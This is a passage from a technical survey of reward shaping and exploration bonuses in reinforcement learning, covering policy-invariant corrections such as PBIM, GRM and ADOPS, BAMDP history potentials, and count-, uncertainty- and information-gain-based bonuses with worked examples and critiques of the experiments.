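Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended PBIM to a family of methods called generalized reward matching, or GRM. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of step i's bonus that the agent repays at step t. The added reward becomes

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ, with i running from 0 to t.

The shares subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. Under these conditions and PBIM's restriction on later actions, the optimal policies stay the same. Forbes and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any potential-based term that meets the end-of-episode condition can be written as a GRM term.

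In the tests, each bonus was cancelled after a fixed delay, or at the last step of the episode if that came sooner. With a delay of zero, every bonus is cancelled immediately and gives the agent no guidance. A delay as long as the episode makes the method equivalent to PBIM.

Here is an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Step | Plain bonus | PBIM | GRM, delay of one step |
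|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.61 |
| Third | 0.40 | −1.79 | −0.56 |
| Discounted total | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |

PBIM's last entry is −(1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9). With a delay of one step, the agent receives 0.5 at the second step, minus 1/0.9 for the first bonus. Under either method, the added rewards from the second step onward have a discounted total of −1.11. If the agent had instead chosen an action with a bonus of 0.2 at that step, PBIM's last entry would have been −1.46 and the discounted total would still have been −1.11, so the size of the bonus can't affect which action is better.

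Since the total bonus is zero for every policy, it can guide the agent only until the agent learns about the deduction at the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues therefore regard the long delay before the deduction in PBIM as useful. But with this delay, the agent receives small gains throughout the episode and a large loss at the end, so it may first learn that states near the end are bad. In a task with a goal, those are the states it needs to reach. A normalized version subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each bonus before the last step, which brings the expected final deduction to about zero.

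### Results in DoorKey and Cliff Walking

DoorKey is a task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps to earn a reward of 1. It sees only part of the 8 × 8 grid. Forbes and colleagues added a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a given square during the episode, counted separately with and without the key.

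The tests include some settings in which this bonus changes the optimal policy. At γ = 0.995, waiting one step loses at most 0.005 of the goal's reward. With α = 0.02, staying on a square for a second step earns a bonus of 0.01, and a third step earns 0.0067, so the agent gains by lingering on each new square. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Fewer steps are better, and figures near 635 mean that the agent almost never reached the goal.

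| Added term | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalized | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalized | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

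As the calculation predicts, the agent with the plain bonus reached the goal at γ = 0.995 but took a slow route, while the agent without a bonus failed to reach it. GRM with a delay of 10 still got the agent to the goal and removed most of the wasted steps. It also trained faster. At α = 0.025, it converged after about 1.2 million training steps, compared with 6.1 million for the plain bonus.

All six corrected versions have the same guarantee, yet at α = 0.02 their results ranged from 36 steps to complete failure. Forbes and colleagues attribute the failure of the one-step delay to successive bonuses usually being almost equal. The agent then receives about F − F/γ on most steps, a small loss that is greatest in the least familiar areas, so early in training it learns to avoid the places it should explore. This explanation may be right, but the experiment gives little evidence about how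 reliable the ranking is, because the published variation is between 16 copies of the environment within a training run, not between repeated runs.

Cliff Walking tests whether a correction can protect an agent from a bonus it doesn't need. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal. It loses 1 per step and 100 for falling, and gains 100 at the goal. The best route takes 13 steps and scores 88. Forbes and colleagues used a Q-learning agent and a bonus called random network distillation (RND). RND rewards the agent for states where one network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. They made the predictor learn very slowly so the bonus would not fade during the test.

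Without a bonus, the agent found the best route in about 500 episodes. With plain RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. In ten runs of each method, only the agents with no bonus and those with a one-step GRM delay, with or without normalization, consistently finished with the 13-step route. The ten-step delay without normalization gave the longest routes.

A second version widened the grid to 50 columns, so that random movements would seldom reach the goal and a bonus should help. The agent without a bonus still finished among the best, with about 48 of a possible 49 points. The cliff experiments therefore support the claim that a correction can limit the damage from a bonus, but not that a corrected bonus leads to a better final policy than no bonus.

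### Long episodes and corrections from value estimates

PBIM cancels earlier bonuses with a penalty at the end of the episode, and this penalty grows with the episode's length. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of about 1.4 after 36 steps, about 620 after 640 steps, and more than 10¹⁹ after 4,500 steps. In the proof, discounting reduces each penalty to exactly 1, but the agent's network has to train on the undiscounted number.

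In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. With PBIM, the agent received final penalties of about the predicted size, almost immediately settled on standing still, and never scored. GRM worked better with shorter delays, and a delay of one step was the best they found.

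ADOPS drops the requirement that bonuses add up to the same total whatever the agent does. An action that is best for the task can then receive a larger total bonus than a worse action, which does no harm because the best action stays best. For example, doubling the environment reward leaves every optimal policy optimal, but no GRM term can do this because the extra total depends on the agent's actions.

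ADOPS needs two sets of value estimates, one for the environment reward (V_E and Q_E) and one for the bonus (V_I). For each action it computes

gap = (V_E − Q_E) − (F + γV_I(s′) − V_I).

The first bracket is the environment reward the action loses compared with the current policy, and the second is the bonus it gains. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS adds min(0, gap − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS adds max(0, gap).

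An agent can watch or go, and its current policy is to go. Watching once reduces its environment reward by 1. With a bonus of 1.2 for watching, the total reward for going minus the total for watching is −0.2, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1 so that going still has the higher total. With a bonus of 0.6, the difference is 0.4, and ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

Now suppose the current policy is to watch forever for 1.2 per step, which has an environment value of 0 and a bonus value of 12. Going gains 10 in environment reward and loses 12 in bonus, so the gap is 2. ADOPS adds 2 for going, which makes going worth 12, the same as watching. The agent has no reason to switch, though once it has switched it has a reason not to switch back. The proof handles such ties by assuming that training never settles on a policy like this one, where changing a single action would be no worse before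 the switch and strictly better after it. Forbes and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for any competent learning algorithm. The proof relies heavily on it, since a small error in either value estimate could turn the tie into a preference for watching.

The value estimates are also poor early in training, so a variant called ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and gradually adds the correction, which reaches full strength at the end. Forbes and colleagues tested the methods in Montezuma's Revenge with RND as the bonus, using 20 training runs for most methods, 10 for each version of GRM and one for each version of PBIM. Both GRM versions scored significantly below plain RND. The researchers also tried fading the bonus to zero by the halfway point, using a method adapted from Behboudian and colleagues. Performance was good at first, but fell as the bonus approached zero and never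 recovered. All three ADOPS variants scored significantly higher than the fading bonus (p < 0.0001 for each).

The advantage over plain RND is less certain. Every variant averaged higher than RND, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for ADOPES, at p = 0.038, which would not be significant after a standard adjustment for testing three variants. The size of the bonus may matter as much as the correction. The agent with the fading bonus did well while its bonus was somewhat below the usual size, and ADOPES learned fastest with the bonus halved. The comparison did not include plain RND with a halved bonus, which would have separated the two effects.

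### Learning as a decision problem about knowledge

PBIM and GRM take back the whole bonus by the end of an episode. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that what an agent has learned keeps its value after the episode ends. They start instead by asking how an agent should behave if it knows that it is learning.

The framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent begins with a probability distribution over possible environments. The state includes both the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed, so its actions change the state partly by changing what it knows. A learning algorithm is a policy in this larger problem, and the best policy explores exactly as much as the expected gains justify.

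In their example, a caterpillar on a weed can eat there for a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has food worth 150 per step with probability 0.1, and otherwise has nothing. Moving between the plants costs 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Eating the weed forever is worth 420. Going to the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600, so the caterpillar should check the bush.

Many common learning algorithms instead compare fixed policies under their current beliefs, ignoring that the agent will change course after learning something. Going to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth only 280, so an agent that makes this comparison eats the weed forever and never finds out about the bush. A bonus for visiting the bush would correct the mistake.

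Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in the larger problem in two. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth to an optimal learner with only its initial beliefs. The *value of information* is how much the agent's observations since then have changed that worth. A caterpillar that has found the bush empty and returned to the weed can expect 420, compared with 600 before it knew, so by this definition its discovery has a value of −180. Looking is still worthwhile on average because good news about the bush would be valuable enough to make up for this risk.

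The division helps predict when a bonus will mislead. Prediction-error and visit-count bonuses approximate the value of information, and they fail when novel observations aren't useful, as with a screen of random noise. A reward for being near the goal approximates the value of opportunity and corrects an agent that starts out too pessimistic about those states. A penalty for surprise instead corrects an agent that starts out too optimistic. This penalty is sensible for a car among erratic drivers, but in a safe environment it can make an agent stare at a wall.

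### Potentials over histories

In this larger problem, a potential φ can depend on the whole history hₜ, and the added term is

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

Lidayan and colleagues proved that a term of this form keeps the best learning algorithm the same, and that any term guaranteed to do so in every such problem must have this form. They also bounded the regret of an algorithm that maximizes the shaped reward over a horizon of k steps. The bound is 2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)), where φ_max and R_max are the largest absolute values of the potential and the reward. If both are 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 118 for 5 steps, which is too loose to be of much use, and about 1 for 50 steps.

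The theorem is about the best way to learn over the agent's whole lifetime. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest return in a single episode. A potential over histories can change which policy that is because, as with ordinary potentials, the term left over at the end of the episode can favour one policy over another.

Lidayan and colleagues therefore also require that φ never decrease during training and that it have an upper limit. For any ε, there is then a point in training after which all of φ's future increases add up to less than ε. From that point on, a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward falls short of the best environment return by at most ε. The proof doesn't establish when that point comes.

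An example with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, illustrates this. The potential φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried, so pulling an untried lever raises it. Once the agent has tried all 100, the added reward at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 for every lever, so the rewarding lever still beats the others by its full original reward. An agent that instead received a bonus for varying its recent choices kept going back to levers that gave no reward.

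A constant reward of −10 per step is harmless only if every episode has the same length, as the proof assumes. Otherwise the agent could gain by ending an episode early, even by failing. The fix is to add to the agent's final reward all the shaping rewards that it would have received from then up to the time limit.

### Bandit and Mountain Car tests

The bandit experiment tests the theorem about learning algorithms. An outer training process adjusts an inner agent, which has ten pulls to divide between two levers. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the inner agent isn't told which is which. Early in training, it switches between the levers too much. Lidayan and colleagues defined a potential equal to the number of times the agent had pulled the first lever that gave a reward, and set it to zero at the tenth pull. In ten training runs, the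 shaping term based on this potential led the outer process to a good inner agent sooner and didn't prevent it from reaching the best one. When they instead added the same count to the reward as a plain bonus, training produced an agent that kept pulling the first lever that gave a reward, even when that lever was the worse one.

In Mountain Car, the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the car receives a reward of −1 per step for up to 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom, again with ten runs each. A direct bonus for the current distance taught the car to stay up on the slopes and avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the bonuses. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the car lost the reward it had gained each time it rolled back down. Using the greatest distance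 so far as a potential over histories helped the car reach the goal sooner, without hurting final performance. This potential has the two required properties, since the greatest distance so far can't decrease and the track has a fixed width. As Lidayan and colleagues note, the failure of the direct bonus depended on its size, so a smaller bonus might have been harmless.

They also converted a prediction-error bonus, which doesn't meet the conditions because it fluctuates. They replaced it with an ordinary potential based on how badly a fixed model predicts each state, and a rising potential based on the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In an eight-state world, the plain bonus trapped the agent between two randomly alternating states, while the converted version led it to the reward at the far end in 20 training runs. However, they wrote the fixed model by hand, and its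 errors were larger further from the start, so the ordinary potential also pointed roughly towards the reward. The rising potential helped when used alone, which is better evidence for the method.

### Replay buffers, learned values and normalized rewards

Most current agents train on stored experience and use learned value estimates and rescaled rewards. The proofs above describe the decision problem and don't cover these techniques, so a designer has to check whether each one preserves the required cancellation.

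A replay buffer stores past transitions for repeated training. For transitions stored before the potential changed, Bahrpeyma distinguishes updating both potentials in the reward from updating only one. Suppose the watch-or-go agent stored its transitions when Φ(A) was 10, the value is now 12, and Φ(goal) is 0. Updating both potentials gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2 for each step of watching and −12 for going. Watching forever is then worth −12 and going is worth −2, so going is still worth 10 more. Updating only the potential at arrival gives 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 0.8 for each step of watching and −10 for going. Watching forever is then worth 8 and going is worth 0, so the agent learns to watch.

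Updating both therefore gives an ordinary potential-based term, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But each update also changes the value network's targets, and Bahrpeyma considers the effect on learning an open question. With PBIM, the program would also have to use every bonus in the episode to recompute the amount subtracted at the end, which it can't do if the buffer holds only isolated transitions.

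The source of the potential also affects what the guarantee covers. If the potential changes on a fixed timetable or with visit counts, including the time or the counts in the state gives a well-defined problem to which the guarantee can apply. A potential taken from the agent's own value network depends on the network's weights and the data that shaped them. Bahrpeyma argues that any guarantee then concerns the combined system of learner and environment, and doesn't establish that the policy is optimal for the original task. ADOPS has a related limit, because its main proof uses exact values while the working version uses estimates.

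Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalization among the practices that can affect these guarantees. Dividing the whole shaped reward by a fixed positive number does not affect them, but many programs divide a bonus by a running estimate of its typical size, which changes over time. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 and, with γ = 0.9, the program must subtract 1.11 from the next step's reward to cancel it. If the divisor doubles between the two steps, the program subtracts only 0.56, which is worth 0.5 after discounting, so half of the bonus remains. A program can avoid this by basing the subtraction on the bonus the agent actually received and leaving the subtraction unscaled.

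Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a fixed limit, can do the same damage by shrinking a large deduction meant to cancel earlier bonuses. It can also change the task. The usual setup for RND in Montezuma's Revenge limits game rewards to between −1 and 1, so the agent gets the same reward for 1,000 points as for 100. Forbes and colleagues instead divided all the game's rewards by 1,000, which preserved their relative sizes.

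## Guarantees for bonuses in agents that learn a model

Policy invariance guarantees that an added reward term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it does not limit how much environment reward the agent loses before it finds that policy. Other guarantees do limit this loss, but they allow the added term to change the optimal policy temporarily so that the agent explores.

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses a criterion called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the criterion limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is worth at least ε less than the optimal policy from the agent's current state. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number must stay below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions,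 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). These steps can come at any time, because an agent may take very long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there.

Other proofs bound the *cumulative regret*, the total regret over all episodes. This regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, N. For example, if it grows like √N, then 100 times as many episodes bring only 10 times the regret, and the average regret per episode falls to a tenth. An agent with sublinear regret must approach the best policy's performance on average, whereas a PAC-MDP agent may stay almost ε short of it forever.

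### R-max and admissible potentials

R-max, a model-based algorithm, has a PAC-MDP guarantee. It treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has tried the pair m times. For known pairs, its model uses the observed average reward and next-state frequencies. For unknown pairs, the model optimistically assumes the highest possible return, R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest one-step reward. The agent always follows the best plan in this model and replans whenever a pair becomes known. It chooses at random only to break ties.

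In the watch-or-go task with γ = 0.9 and no added reward, the largest reward is 10, so R-max starts by valuing both actions at 100. Suppose m = 5 and the agent breaks this tie by watching. After five steps of watching, the value of watching falls to 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the agent goes. After it has gone five times, in five episodes, going has its true value of 10 and watching is worth 9, so the agent goes at once from then on. If it breaks the first tie differently, the order changes, but it still watches five times in all.

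Strehl and Littman's proof for a related algorithm shows why this works in general. The agent's plan either stays among known pairs or has a good chance of reaching an unknown one. If it stays, the model is accurate for the pairs it visits, and because the model's value estimates for the alternatives are not too low, the plan is close to optimal. If it reaches an unknown pair, the agent gains a sample, which can happen only m times for each pair.

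R-max explores everything that its assumed maximum makes attractive, even where a designer knows that there is little to find. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added potentials to it. They proved that R-max keeps its PAC-MDP guarantee if the potential is *admissible*, a condition that Grzes and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state as

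Φ(s) ≥ max Q(s, a) for every state s,

with the maximum over the actions a and Q as the true optimal action-value. The potential may overestimate what a state is worth but must never underestimate it.

If the planner gives an unknown pair in state s a shaped value of zero, the pair's ordinary value is Φ(s), because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from all values in that state. The potential therefore replaces the single optimistic number with a separate one for each state. The condition is needed because the proof still requires each of these numbers to be optimistic.

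Suppose a door in state A leads to a side room, and the designer knows that the room is worth at most 8. Once the agent has learned that going to the goal is worth 10, plain R-max still assigns entering the room a value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and has to try every action there m times. With a potential of 8 for the room, entering it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent does not explore the room.

Suppose that watching gives an environment reward of 0.5 per step, so that watching forever is worth 5, and that the agent has learned this but has never tried going. If Φ(A) is 12, going has an assumed value of 12, so the agent tries it and learns that it is worth 10. If Φ(A) is 4, going has an assumed value of 4, so the agent watches forever, with a regret of 5 in every episode, and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. This happens even though the shaping term is potential-based and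 going is still the optimal policy for the shaped reward. A Q-learning agent with the same potential would eventually reach the goal through a random action, but R-max explores only through its optimism.

Grześ gives a looser rule for unknown states, which requires their potential to be at least zero. The rule also requires a potential of zero at goals and the same constant potential for all known states. In this version, unknown states keep R-max's high value and the potential is added to it, so a potential of zero does not reduce optimism. A designer needs to check which version a program uses before choosing the potentials.

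Admissibility also has a counterpart in route-finding. Search algorithms such as A* can miss the shortest route if they overestimate the remaining distance. Straight-line distance is a safe estimate because no road is shorter. Grzes and Kudenko apply the same idea to R-max. Their agent computes potentials from a second model in which there are no walls and every action has its expected effect. A state's value in that model is at least its true value, provided that chance only hinders the agent. A slippery floor that carries the agent through an otherwise impassable gap would violate this condition. The agent updates the second model with its experience, which makes the potentials more informative but has a small chance of pushing a potential below the true value. The algorithm therefore gives the no-walls assumption more weight again if no new state-action pair becomes known for a set number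 of episodes.

### Potentials that guide a Bayesian planner

In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015) use potentials to decide where a planner should spend its computing time. Their agent knows the reward function and holds a belief b, a probability distribution over possible transition functions. The potential Φ(s, b) depends on both the state and the belief, so it can change as the agent learns, as can the potentials that Lidayan and colleagues define over histories.

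Computing the best plan exactly is infeasible in most such problems, so the planner grows a tree of possible actions and outcomes until its time runs out. Each leaf has a lower and an upper bound on its value. The planner follows the actions with the highest upper bounds and expands the leaf that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the root. When time is up, it takes the action with the highest lower bound.

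Under shaped rewards, every true value falls by Φ, so it is natural to subtract Φ from both bounds at each new leaf. Kim and colleagues proved that a planner that does this expands the same leaves as it would without shaping, because the subtraction cancels the shaping rewards on the path to each leaf. Changing the starting estimates in Q-learning can cancel shaping rewards in the same way.

They therefore subtract Φ from the lower bound only, and subtract the smallest potential anywhere, Φ_min, from the upper bound. Suppose two leaves each have an ordinary lower bound of 0 and upper bound of 10, their potentials are 8 and 2, and Φ_min is 2. Converted back to ordinary values, both lower bounds remain 0, but the upper bounds become 16 and 10, so the planner searches the leaf with the higher potential first. The planner picks the same action from a given tree as it would without shaping, because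 the lower bounds haven't changed. Although the bounds converge to the correct value with enough time, a poor potential can waste limited planning time and leave the planner with a worse tree.

Kim and colleagues propose two potentials that require no knowledge of the particular task. The first is the average optimal value in several environments sampled from the belief, with each environment weighted by its current probability. The second is the optimal value in a single model with a bonus of β/(1 + n) for an action that the agent has taken n times. They recompute both at intervals and store the results so that the same state and belief always get the same potential. Both potentials improved learning on standard benchmark problems.

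### Bonuses based on counts

A planner can also add a count-based bonus directly to the reward. Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB computes its action-values from

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a).

R̂ and T̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies that the agent has observed, and the sum runs over the next states s′. n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β is a constant.

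The square root in the bonus comes from the margin of error of an average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of n independent samples is within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 this margin is 0.43 after 10 samples and 0.21 after 40, so four times the data halves it. The bonus makes up for how much the agent may have undervalued an action because of sampling error. A related algorithm, MBIE, searches all the models that fit the data to within such margins and plans in the most favourable one. MBIE-EB replaces that search with the bonus. Strehl and Littman proved that both algorithms are PAC-MDP.

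Suppose the watch-or-go agent already knows what going does, and its nth step of watching earns a bonus of 3/√n. Each step of watching lowers the value of going from 10 to 9, so the agent watches only if the bonus is more than 1. The bonus is 3 for the first step, 1.5 for the fourth and 1.06 for the eighth. It would be exactly 1 for the ninth, so the agent watches eight times and then goes to the goal. A planner that treats the current bonus as permanent has the same threshold, because it values watching forever at ten times the bonus and going at 10.

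The bonus changes the optimal policy for only eight steps. The environment return in that first episode is 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3, so the regret is 5.7. Total regret stays at 5.7 if the count carries over to later episodes, but if the count restarts in every episode, the loss recurs each time and the guarantee no longer holds.

With a bonus of 30/√n, the agent watches 899 times before it goes, so making β ten times as large means it takes about a hundred times as many steps. If β is too small, a few unlucky samples can make the agent permanently avoid a good action.

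A β large enough for the proof can be impractical. Strehl and Littman's bound for MBIE contains the factor |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this factor alone gives 200 billion steps, before constants and logarithms. The bound covers the worst case, and most environments are much easier. Still, *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore too much and collect little reward for a long time. Researchers have rarely published experiments with these algorithms, or have tuned the constants until the guarantee no longer applied. In *V-MAX*, Rao and Whiteson attribute R-max's poor results to its random exploration of a state until it has enough samples there.

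Potentials can also affect regret bounds. UCRL2, another algorithm that plans in the most favourable plausible model, has a regret bound that scales with the maximum expected hitting cost, as *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) explains. This is roughly the reward an agent must give up to travel between the two states hardest to connect. Shaping with a potential changes the rewards along the way, so it can change the hitting cost, and therefore the bound, without changing which policies are near-optimal.

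### SOMBRL: reward plus uncertainty in the mean model

Counts are of little use to a robot whose joint angles never repeat exactly. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, replace them with the epistemic uncertainty of a learned model. After each episode n, the agent fits a model with a mean prediction μₙ of the next state and an uncertainty σₙ about that prediction. It then looks for the policy π that maximizes

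Jₙ(π) = E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + λₙ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The agent simulates the whole T-step episode in the mean model, adding random noise to each transition. The weight λₙ sets the size of the bonus. At λₙ = 0 the agent plans for the environment reward alone, and as λₙ grows it comes closer to pure exploration.

Earlier optimistic planners searched over policies and plausible models together. The most efficient of them, HUCRL, adds one imaginary control for each state variable, which lets the planner push that variable in a favourable direction as far as the uncertainty allows. The simulated humanoid in the experiments of Sukhija and colleagues has 21 controls and 67 state variables, so the planner would have to choose 88 controls. SOMBRL only changes the reward, so it works with any existing planner.

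The proof depends on Jₙ(π) being at least as high as the true return of every policy. Run one policy in the mean model and compare it with the same policy in the real environment. At each step the two predictions of the next state differ by some error, and the returns from there on differ too. Because the environment adds Gaussian noise to every transition, two predictions that lie close together lead to almost the same spread of next states, so a small error can change the expected return only a little. If the model is *calibrated*, meaning that the true next state before noise lies within β times σₙ of the prediction, then σₙ limits the error as well. Adding up the steps gives

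|true return − return in the mean model| ≤ λₙ × (total uncertainty along the imagined path).

The bonus is the right-hand side, so adding it to the return in the mean model gives at least the true return.

Suppose the mean model predicts that going is worth 6 and watching is worth 8. Going also gets a bonus of 5 because the agent has little data on it, while watching has almost no uncertainty and so almost no bonus. Going scores 11, so the agent tries it. If going is truly worth 10, the agent has found the better action. If it is worth 4, the agent loses 4 compared with watching, but it gains data, and the bonus for going shrinks. Sukhija and colleagues show in general that the regret of an episode is at most (2λₙ + λₙ²) times the uncertainty along the path the agent actually takes, so large losses can occur only where the agent still has much to learn.

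It follows that the cumulative regret after N episodes is at most of the order of

Γ^(3/2) √N.

Γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that N episodes could reveal about the environment. It measures how hard the environment is to learn. The proof assumes bounded rewards, continuous dynamics and policies, Gaussian noise of known size, and an environment in the class of functions the model can represent. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives σₙ by formula and is calibrated for such functions. Sukhija and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of noise, to discounted returns, and to an agent that can never restart. In the last case, the agent updates its policy only when it has accumulated enough uncertainty since the previous update.

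For very smooth environments, Γ grows like (log N)^(D+1), where D is the number of state and action variables, so the regret is sublinear. But with D = 4, and leaving out constants, the bound falls below N only after about 10²⁷ episodes, so it is too loose to predict the result of a thousand episodes. For rougher functions, described by Matérn kernels with smoothness ν, the growth rates listed in the paper make the bound sublinear only if ν is greater than D, which is 88 for the humanoid.

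The weight in the proof is also very large. It is

λ = C · T · (1 + √d) · β/w,

where C is the larger of the highest reward and the highest uncertainty, d is the number of state variables and w is the standard deviation of the noise. For an episode of 100 steps with C = 1, d = 4, β = 2 and w = 0.1, λ is 6,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 6 to the reward for one step, six times the most that the task can pay. In the experiments, Sukhija and colleagues tuned the weight by a heuristic instead, so the regret bound doesn't cover the agents that they tested.

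### SOMBRL on simulated tasks and a model car

SOMBRL performed best of the methods tested with Gaussian processes on the pendulum and Mountain Car tasks, and HUCRL took about three times as much computing time. On larger tasks, Sukhija and colleagues measured uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. The version without a bonus failed on Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, while SOMBRL solved both.

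For control from camera images, they added the bonus to Dreamer, an agent that trains on imagined trajectories, and took the measure of disagreement from an earlier agent called Plan2Explore. The bonus made no difference on most tasks, but it helped with spinning an object with a finger and with Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards in which plain Dreamer never scored. It also helped when they penalized large movements. Plain Dreamer then failed at pole balancing and finger spinning, while the agent with the bonus earned much higher returns. One would expect this failure from an agent that is penalized as soon as it moves but finds the reward only after exploring.

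The hardest test used a real radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. Sukhija and colleagues first varied the reward in simulation. The bonus made little difference when the reward guided the car all the way, but as they made the reward rarer, the agent without a bonus got worse and finally failed. With the rare reward on the real car, SOMBRL learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The agent without the bonus succeeded in one of five attempts and learned to stay where it was in the other four.

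These results come from five training runs per method, and the car experiment used a reward chosen to make exploration hard. They are good evidence that an uncertainty bonus helps when rewards are rare. They also fit the results of Nuijten and de Vries, who found that a weight of zero worked best on a task that random movements could almost solve. The five-run results don't test the regret bound, since a good agent's return can rise over a few hundred episodes whether or not its total regret is sublinear.

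### Information gain and bonuses that vanish

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a bonus equal to the *information gain*, the amount by which a new observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. A planner needs the bonus before it has made the observation, so they use the expected gain:

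expected gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose an ensemble predicts a coin toss. If every network gives heads a probability of one half, the average prediction and each single prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. The bonus is the difference between the two, so it is zero when all the networks predict a fair coin. If half the networks give heads a probability of one and the other half give it a probability of zero, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each single prediction has an entropy of zero. The bonus is then 1 bit, and one toss would show which networks are wrong.

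Caron and colleagues proved that this bonus converges to zero as data accumulate, if the agent's beliefs converge on the truth. The value of each policy under the shaped reward then converges to its value under the environment reward. A bonus for prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment. Unlike the regret bound for SOMBRL, the proof doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses in the meantime. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs become correct, which requires data from the parts of the environment that matter, and an agent that stops visiting a region gets no more data from it.

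The rate of convergence depends on the number of variables. A count bonus falls as 1/√n, so four times as many visits halve it. The rate that Caron and colleagues give is n^(−1/(2 + D/α)), where D is the number of variables and α measures how smooth the environment is. With D = 4 and α = 2, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. With D = 88 it would take about 70 trillion times as much. (The two values of n aren't quite comparable, since a count refers to one state and action and this n to all the data. Choosing where to collect data can also improve the rate.)

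They tested the idea in a version of Mountain Car with more noise at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. As the model learned, the expected information gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above it. A planning agent reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with the information-gain bonus and in 8 of 20 with an entropy bonus. With uniform noise, the figures were 17 and 10. In a set of mazes, a model-free agent with the information-gain bonus needed far more steps than the planner with the same bonus, but the planner without a bonus did little better than a model-free agent.

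### Assumptions that large neural world models may break

Calibration is probably the most fragile assumption. The networks in an ensemble usually share a design and train on the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. If they all predict that a closed door never opens, their disagreement is zero, and so is the bonus for trying the handle, even though the error is large. Like R-max with a potential that is too low, the agent then undervalues an action and has no reason to collect the data that would correct its estimate. Gaussian processes avoid this problem only when the environment belongs to the class of functions they assume.

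The proof for SOMBRL also assumes that the agent observes the state and knows the reward function. An agent that learns from images has to learn a compressed description of the state, which changes during training, and often has to learn the reward as well. Uncertainty in that description may not match uncertainty about the environment, and a bonus for uncertain transitions doesn't account for errors in the predicted reward. Counts have a similar problem because two camera images are almost never identical. If a program treats every image as a new state, the count n stays at 1 and a bonus of 3/√n stays at 3. Researchers instead use *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how familiar an image is from a learned density model, but a bonus based on them depends on how well that model generalizes.

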